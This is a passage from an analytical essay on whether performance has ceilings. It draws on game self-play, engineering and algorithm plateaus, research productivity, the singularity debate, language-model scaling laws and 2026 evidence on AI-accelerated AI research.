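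Games are close to ideal for machine learning because their rules never change, a computer can simulate them exactly, and every game ends with an undisputed result. Regan remarks that a chess professional may consider 50 serious games a year a lot. At that rate, it would take 65,000 years to play the 3.25 million games that Braun's program played in its two and a half days of training. Playing against itself also gave the program an opponent that improved exactly as fast as it did, so it never ran out of suitable problems.

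Nothing special happened at the human level in any of these games. The limits on human brains have little to do with the point at which better play stops improving results. I think the same should hold fairly widely, for other tasks in which a machine can practise easily and get a reliable verdict each time. Mathematics with automatic proof checking comes close to meeting these conditions, and so do parts of programming.

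A slope such as 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute applies to one method, one game and one scoring system, and the corresponding figure for designing drugs, say, could be much higher or much lower. Jones's small boards also have no obvious counterpart outside games. Results on a 5×5 Hex board presumably predict results on a 9×9 board so well because the rules are the same. Nobody knows how to build a scaled-down economy that would predict the real one as well, and a government that gets its policy wrong can't restart the economy and try again three million times.

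## Where performance has levelled off in the history of technology

Engineers have spent three centuries improving machines that do much messier jobs than playing board games. For some machines, physics sets a known maximum performance, so we can see how close engineers came to it before progress slowed. Many machines do things that animals already did, such as flying, pulling or seeing. If the level evolution reached were a natural stopping place, engineering progress should often slow near it.

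### Three common curves

Moore's law is best known as the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In its general form, it holds that the cost of a technology falls exponentially over time:

cost = *C* × e^(−*mt*)

Here *C* is the starting cost, *t* is the time in years and *m* is the rate of improvement. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, relates cost to experience instead:

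cost = *C* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is the total number of units ever made. Each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is 29 per cent if *w* is 0.5.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Computing hardware improved faster than most of the other technologies, but the shape of its curve was not unusual.

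The two laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If *x* grows as e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *m* = *w* × *g*. For example, if *w* is 0.5 and production grows at a rate of 0.2 a year, cost falls tenfold every 23 years. But the first tenfold cut requires total production to grow 100-fold, and the second requires it to reach 10,000 times the original amount. The same technology therefore improves at a constant rate over time but with diminishing returns to effort.

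Neither law has a ceiling. An S-shaped curve does, and its usual formula is the logistic:

performance = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *t*₀ is when performance reaches half the ceiling. Well before *t*₀, the curve is almost exponential. The table compares the curve with a true exponential for a technology that starts at 1 per cent of its ceiling and initially doubles about once a year.

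| Years | Exponential (per cent of the ceiling) | S-shaped curve (per cent of the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

After three years, slightly noisy data would make the curves impossible to tell apart. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model extended the accelerating trend and predicted an infinite population in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

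### Engines, lamps and solar cells

A heat engine turns heat into motion, and the largest share of the heat it can convert is 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot, where both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 converted about half a per cent. Its steam was at roughly 100 °C, so even a perfect engine at that temperature would have converted only about 21 per cent. Modern gas turbines run at about 1,600 °C, which raises the limit to about 85 per cent, and the best power stations convert about 64 per cent. Engineers have improved efficiency more than a hundredfold since 1712, but at today's temperatures they can improve it by at most another third.

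By around 1960, the best steam power stations turned about 40 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity. That share then rose little for decades, because hotter steam damaged the steels that operators could afford. Engineers got past that level by adding a gas turbine and using its hot exhaust to make the steam.

Electric lighting stalled in a similar way. Edison's early bulbs gave about 2 lumens (a measure of visible light) per watt. Ordinary tungsten bulbs gave about 15 for most of the twentieth century, because a hotter filament is more efficient but burns out sooner. White LEDs, which have no filament, now give more than 200. Because of how the eye responds to different colours, good white light can't exceed roughly 350 lumens per watt, so LEDs can improve by less than a factor of two.

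| Technology | Early level | Recent best | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat engines | 0.5 per cent | 64 per cent | 85 per cent at today's temperatures |
| White electric light (lumens per watt) | 2 | Over 200 | About 350 |
| Silicon solar cells | 6 per cent | 27 per cent | 29 per cent |

Silicon solar cells are closer still to their efficiency limit, but experimental cells with a second material stacked on top have already passed 34 per cent. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the mid-1970s. Progress has therefore been enormous when measured by the cost of electricity, even though the efficiency of silicon has nearly stopped improving.

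In all three cases, one design stopped improving and a different design went on to do better. The same happened in Jones's experiments with Hex, where each network levelled off and a larger one overtook it. A plateau in a single design is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling for the task. But efficiency does have a maximum, and once a machine has passed half of it, no invention can double the machine's efficiency.

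Performance can also level off far below any physical limit. Airliners cruise no faster today than the Boeing 707 did in the late 1950s. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound until it retired in 2003, burned too much fuel and made too much noise to replace ordinary jets, and passengers didn't value the extra speed enough to pay for it.

### Machines and organisms

None of those plateaus was related to what animals can do. Where the two can be compared, machines have often far outperformed animals.

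| Ability | Organism | Machine | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in level flight | Common swift, 110 km/h | SR-71 jet, 3,500 km/h | 32 times |
| Sustained power | Horse, 750 watts | Large ship's diesel engine, 80 million watts | About 100,000 times |
| Finest visible detail | Human eye, 1 arcminute | Hubble Space Telescope, 0.06 arcseconds | About 1,000 times |
| Share of fuel energy turned into motion | Muscle, about 25 per cent | The same diesel engine, about 50 per cent | 2 times |

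Aircraft kept getting faster after they matched the speed of birds. The official speed record was 110 km/h in October 1910, about the speed of a swift, and had reached 204 km/h by September 1913.

Evolution brought the human eye close to a physical limit. Light spreads out as it passes through an opening, so an eye or telescope of width *D* cannot separate details closer together than about 1.22 × λ/*D* radians, where λ is the wavelength. For green light and a pupil 3 millimetres wide, the limit is about 0.8 arcminutes, and people with good eyesight can see details of about 1 arcminute. A better-designed eye with the same pupil would see only slightly more sharply. The Hubble telescope sees much more sharply because its mirror is 800 times as wide as the pupil. Some enzymes are also at a limit. Triosephosphate isomerase, which helps cells break down sugar, works almost as fast as molecules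 can drift into it.

So nature occasionally reaches the highest performance possible, but only for an organism of a given size doing a narrowly defined job. Cannell's limit is of this kind. It applies to a ten-watt brain and doesn't restrict a larger machine, just as the size of the human pupil doesn't restrict the size of a telescope.

Biology still outperforms technology in some respects. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit weighing a few hundred grams flew about 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania in eleven days without landing, and no drone of that weight can fly nearly as far. Good spider silk absorbs about three times as much energy before breaking as the same volume of Kevlar. No factory can copy itself, but a bacterium can build a complete copy of itself in about an hour from sugar and a few salts.

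Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick. Machines far outperform animals in power and speed partly because engineers can make them bigger and give them more fuel. If competitors had to weigh 300 grams, find their own food and heal their own injuries, animals would win nearly everything. The famous comparisons also come from areas where engineers saw a reason to compete, and nobody has compared organisms with machines on a random sample of abilities. The study of 62 technologies has a milder form of the same problem. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten years of data, but people are less likely to keep records of a technology that failed early.

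The comparisons show that the evolved level is not generally a barrier. They are much weaker evidence about how far thinking can improve, because the gain varies so much between abilities, from a factor of 2 for engine efficiency to a factor of 100,000 for power.

### Algorithms at their proven best

Mathematics can also limit performance, and in computing people have often reached the limit. A list of *n* items can start in *n*! orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Any method that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons for some lists. For a million items, that is 18.49 million. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 18.95 million, so even a superintelligence could not devise a comparison sort that lowers this maximum by more than 2.5 per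 cent.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied how common such levelling off is among algorithms. They collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, each family a set of methods for solving one problem exactly, and traced the improvements through more than 1,100 research papers. Nearly half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because a far quicker method had replaced one whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem. For problems with a million data points, the typical family became 15 per cent faster each year.

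About a third of the algorithm families improved during the 1970s, but only 7 per cent did in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson suggested that some algorithms might already be optimal, that the easy ideas might have run out, or that researchers might have moved to approximate methods. They did not determine which explanation was right.

Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, looked up the best proven minimum number of steps for each of the 113 problems. In 64 per cent of them, the best known algorithm matched that minimum, apart from a constant factor. Another 15 per cent were close, and only four problems had room for an exponential improvement. One problem with a matching algorithm is how to multiply a chain of matrices (tables of numbers) in the order that takes the fewest operations. Trying every order takes exponential time. By 1973 there was a method that took about *n*³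 steps, and in 1981 Hu and Shing found one that took about *n* log *n*. In the 1990s two teams proved that no method could do better.

Progress in reducing algorithms' memory use also stopped early. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, found that in nearly 80 per cent of algorithm families, memory use still grows just as fast with problem size as it did in the first published algorithm. They could not tell whether improvements are hard to find or whether the first algorithm is often already the best.

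Liu's count is the strongest evidence in this section for a ceiling that people can reach on their own. But textbook problems are unusually tidy and well studied, and a large constant factor can matter a great deal in practice. Liu also counted a group of hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem, as optimal, although nobody has proved that a fast exact method for them is impossible.

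About 15 per cent of the proven minimums relied on unproved conjectures, one of which has turned out to be false. Sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare strands of DNA, takes about *n*² steps. The argument that no method could do much better assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic proved the weaker hypothesis false, and therefore the stronger one too (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler proof.

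This doesn't supply a faster way to align DNA, but it removes the reason for thinking there can't be one. The refutation also brings no immediate practical benefit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm merely tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

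People had believed in such limits partly because so many researchers had failed to beat them. A draft written two years earlier, which the same blog published as Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), lists such failures as the first reason to believe two similar conjectures, though its writer admitted that this was "not mathematical evidence". Decades of failure by clever people show that a problem is hard for people, but only a proof can show that it would also defeat a better mind.

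### More researchers for every doubling

Even where performance has no ceiling, further progress can require more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage growth each researcher contributes. The density of transistors on chips kept doubling about every two years, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

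Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the 18-fold increase in researchers is spread evenly over those doublings, each one needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, progress would have slowed considerably but not come close to stopping. Each doubling would have taken about 14 per cent longer than the last, so density would have doubled about ten times by 2014, making chips roughly a thousand times denser instead of about three million times.

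Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern wherever they looked, and Thorstad collects other examples. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s, they won approval for fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while crop yield growth fell by 15 per cent.

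It is debatable whether the chip figures show that ideas became harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls exponential growth an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, the next one adds about 33 million times as much density as the first did. If it takes 18 times as many people, each of them adds nearly two million times as much density as a researcher in the early 1970s. Returns per researcher therefore rose enormously in transistors, even though they fell sharply in percentage terms. The percentage is the better measure if each doubling is worth about the same to users, but that is an assumption about how people use chips.

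Density may also be too narrow a measure. In a book from the OECD, Kressel agrees that doubling density has become harder but argues that much research now goes into other improvements, such as energy efficiency. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. The additional researchers therefore worked on more than density, and the 18-fold figure probably overstates the fall in what each researcher achieves.

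### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses this history to argue against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad stresses how much growth this requires. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

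Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement. Bottlenecks would slow progress further. If a tenth of a job cannot go any faster, speeding up the rest can never make the whole job more than ten times faster. Chips also face physical constraints, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

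Chalmers had offered Alan Turing as evidence against levelling off. He argued that Turing differed only slightly from an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. Steep gains at one point do not show that gains stay steep. The same objection applies to the step from chimpanzees to people.

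Thorstad's argument from performance is less convincing. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains. Chollet, in *The Singularity is not coming*, makes a similar claim about science as a whole. Thorstad challenges opponents to name a measure that rises exponentially, but in chess and Go the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially as Elo rises linearly.

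The best reply to the argument from research productivity is that progress depends on total research effort, which can grow faster than productivity falls. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth include diminishing returns. If each doubling of capability needs 14 per cent more research than the last, as in the chip figures, better AI systems could supply the increase by doing some of the research.

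| Extra research effort that each doubling brings | Time for the 1st doubling | Time for the 10th | Time for the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 6.5 years | 24 years |
| 14 per cent | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 30 per cent | 2 years | 7 months | 2 months |

In the last row, research productivity falls just as fast as in the others, but effort grows faster than productivity falls. If nothing interfered, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 16 years. Thorstad is right that small declines compound over many rounds, but so do small increases in effort. We therefore can't tell from falling research productivity whether progress will speed up or slow down unless we also know how much research effort each improvement adds.

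The reply leaves fast progress possible, but it doesn't make the curve steeper. In every row of the table, each doubling takes 14 per cent more research than the one before. Thorstad's argument is about speed and sets no limit on how far AI could eventually go. An AI that improved by 2 per cent a year would still become a thousand times more intelligent (if such a multiple means anything), though it would take almost 350 years.

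Extra researchers also help only if they have something useful to do. A million AI systems could read every paper on chip design in an afternoon but still have to wait years for a new factory. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions like this to eventually slow runaway growth, producing an S-shaped curve. They consider it unknown at what point this slowing would begin in AI research, which AI systems have only begun to automate.

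## Returns to compute and research in language models

Researchers have measured how much language models improve as computing power increases by many orders of magnitude. Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers teach it to reason, use tools and follow instructions, chiefly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Pretraining loss falls along a regular curve as models grow, so we know roughly how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers it, but it is much harder to say how useful a lower loss is.

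### What ten times the compute buys

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

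The usual formula, known as a scaling law, is:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, because no one can know exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but never reach zero.

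Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and got an irreducible loss of about 1.69. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later reconstructed the results of 240 training runs from one of DeepMind's graphs. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they showed that the original formula fitted these results poorly and gave a corrected one:

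loss = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with ten times the compute can make both *N* and *D* about 3.2 times as large. The table starts from DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Compute (multiple of Chinchilla's) | Predicted loss | Loss above the irreducible part | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
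|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 | |
| 10 | 1.921 | 0.104 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 1.863 | 0.046 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor. Returns diminish faster than in Hex, where each tenfold increase added the same number of Elo points.

The floor, *E*, is uncertain because nobody has trained a model that reaches it. It has to be estimated by extending the fitted curve, and *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the "estimated irreducible loss". The original and corrected fits give values of *E* that differ by 0.12, which is most of the 0.157 by which Chinchilla's loss could still fall.

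Researchers still disagree about the best formula and how best to fit it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in the most popular fitting method. *Skaling* (2026) tests a modified law that usually predicts unseen training runs better than Hoffmann's. For the most distant predictions, the modified law cut the error about sixfold in one test but barely reduced it in another.

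### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

A gain of 0.053 is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict, so it could reflect a much larger gain on a few hard ones. If the whole gain fell on the one token in a hundred where the writer makes a real decision, the loss on those tokens would fall by 5.3, and the model would give the correct token about 200 times as much probability as before.

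Small gains also matter more when a task has many steps, as in the earlier example of winning 100 games in a row. Akshit Sinha and colleagues calculated this effect for language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *p*^*n*. It therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

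| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds of no mistake | Steps at a 90 per cent chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 7 | 1 |
| 99 per cent | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9 per cent | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99 per cent | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point, yet it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The table assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Sinha's team tested models on keeping a running total, and gave them the full plan so that they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. This was also true of larger models, but mostly not of models trained to reason before answering. A model that checks its work can do better than the table suggests. If a job depends on a single idea that the model cannot find, accuracy on the other steps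 won't help.

How far this offsets the falling returns in loss depends on how fast mistakes become rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that mistakes per step fall by about a third with each tenfold increase in compute, as the loss above the floor does. A model that could manage 69 steps would then manage 104, 157 and 236 after one, two and three such increases. Each tenfold increase adds more steps than the one before (35, 53 and then 79). Returns per unit of compute still fall, because adding the last 79 steps takes a hundred times as much extra compute as adding the first 35.

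METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their "time horizons" on real software work. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that a steady doubling of the time horizon need not reflect a steady rise in ability.

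The time horizon's growth rate is better established than its exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a plausible error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost of thinking

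Reinforcement learning has a different curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on training runs and recorded the share of unseen problems each model solved. An S-shaped curve described the results well:

score = *s* + (*a* − *s*) / (1 + (*m*/*C*)^*b*)

Here *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *s* is the starting score, *a* is the score at which the curve levels off, *m* is the compute needed for half the total gain, and *b* sets how sharply the score rises. A hypothetical model with *s* = 20 per cent, *a* = 60 per cent, *b* = 1 and *m* = 1,000 hours would score 40 per cent after 1,000 hours, 56 per cent after 10,000 and 59.6 per cent after 100,000.

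Khatri's team found that many technical choices changed how quickly a model approached its plateau but barely changed the plateau's height. A larger model levelled off higher, as the larger networks did in Hex. The score is a percentage and has to flatten eventually, so these plateaus are not evidence of a limit on reinforcement learning in general, or on ability.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the costs are the bigger obstacle. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he examined graphs that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Raising o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 per cent took 100 times as much computation when it answered the questions. Ord estimates that the same improvement from reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much training. Labs could afford large early increases in reinforcement learning because they had started with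 very little. Once it takes up a sizeable part of the training budget, a further hundredfold increase becomes very expensive.

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning also comes from teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning. Users pay for this longer reasoning each time they run a model, whereas training is a one-time cost to developers. Ord later argued that the cost of running AI agents was rising exponentially, and that the hourly cost of some models was already close to a human wage.

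Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* gives a more hopeful account of where the recent gains came from. One of its readers proposed checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than their time horizon. If both double at the same rate, an hour's worth of work costs the same as before.

Better methods also keep reducing the compute or money needed for a given result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute or price for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months, a three- to fourfold fall each year. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, since one covers training compute and another the price of using a finished model. Still, they suggest that the costs Ord describes are more of a problem for someone who wants the best result now than for someone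 who can wait two years.

### The loss figures of 2026

Until recently, the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). OpenAI tested all 13 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a "compressor", because a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space, and argues that progress in compressors explains much of the progress in AI.

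The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model with that loss gives to the right token.

| Point on the scale | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 per cent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 per cent |
| Model that began to produce important new mathematics | 0.76 | 47 per cent |
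| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 per cent |

These losses are not comparable with those in DeepMind's formula, which were measured on ordinary text. Code is easier to predict, so its loss is lower.

METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

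When compute grows at a steady exponential rate, a scaling law predicts that each year will remove a smaller amount of loss than the last. Progress in 2026 did not follow this pattern, so either compute grew much faster that year or developers began to get more from it.

The slow period exaggerates the contrast, though, because any rate looks fast after a long standstill. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the autumn of 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of only about 0.04 a year.

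The graph also plots loss against date rather than compute or research, so it can't show how loss changes with either. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute.

Even with the compute figures, we would need to know the floor, or irreducible loss, to judge how impressive a fall in loss is. Suppose that OpenAI's loss follows the same law as DeepMind's, with each tenfold increase in compute removing about a third of the loss above the floor. Reducing the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 5 times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 125 times as much if it is 0.65.

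Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

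Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published that curve partly to warn against relying on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture anything the model learns from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while barely changing loss.

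Researchers often compare finished models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from many tests into one number, adjusting for their difficulty. Its scale is arbitrary, like that of IQ. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

GPT-4 scores 126 on the index and GPT-5.2 scores 153, a larger gap than between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between the two models, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from letting the models think for longer.

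Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured progress at equal pretraining loss across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, newer ones scored higher, by 6.9 ECI points for each year of difference in release date. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about half as fast as progress overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov isn't sure that this result holds for the leading companies' private models.

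When OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in February 2026, neither ECI nor METR's similar index showed a matching change. Techkoll describes METR's tentative explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use extra reasoning tokens, and progress in that skill can raise test scores even if the loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from this skill until early 2026 and more from pretraining since then, while its overall pace stayed about the same.

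The earlier acceleration, which began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, does show up in ECI. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason. Progress sped up on three of the four capability measures Epoch AI checked. The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not targeted that kind of task with reinforcement learning, which may be why progress on it did not speed up.

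That exception matters when using ECI as a measure of general intelligence. If developers train hardest on the skills that popular tests measure, an index built from those tests will rise faster than overall ability.

### Explaining the acceleration

Progress has accelerated both in the loss of OpenAI's models and in the capability of Anthropic's models. Many people credit AI with both accelerations, since AI systems now do much of the programming at these companies.

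A backlog of ordinary human research could also explain the change in OpenAI's loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the loss changed at almost the same time. On this account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied the backlog, and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but treats it as the explanation that others have to improve on. It fits the long flat stretch better than AI assistance does, and it implies that the pace of 2026 can't last once the backlog runs out.

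Measurement problems could also partly explain the shape of the graph. Toby Ord has raised this worry, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look slightly worse than they are. That might help explain the flat stretch after GPT-4, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

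Better training data is another possible explanation. Recent models learn from more code, and the test consists of code, so the loss could fall quickly without much general improvement. Ivanov's results are evidence against this, because losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together across the 19 open models, and the main finding was the same whichever loss was used.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from every developer gave a ratio of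 1.4.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust.

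Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase makes each researcher more than twice as productive.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. In this reading, the doubling of the ECI trend in 2024 was a doubling at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the best models to be improving at four times the original rate by now, which they are not. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

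This is a good objection, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together fits it fairly well. The objection is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement about the current cause, which rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't see. The public data can't settle the matter. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's large Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. The two explanations still predict different trends, with a late start in reinforcement learning giving one increase in speed and then a straight line, and AI assistance continuing to raise the speed as the assistants improve.

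The explanations also have different implications for the steepness of the curve. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Only the last link relates optimisation pressure to capability. If AI assistance doubled total effort and progress doubled with it, each unit of effort produced about as much progress as before, but if progress doubled while effort grew less, each unit must have produced more. Davidson concludes that people who doubt AI's contribution should instead raise their estimate of the returns to research.

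That conclusion holds for that period, but one good discovery can raise returns for a while without changing the long-run trend. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may have been such a discovery. It made progress easier for everyone who adopted it, but they can gain from adopting it only once.

### Where people would stand on the loss axis

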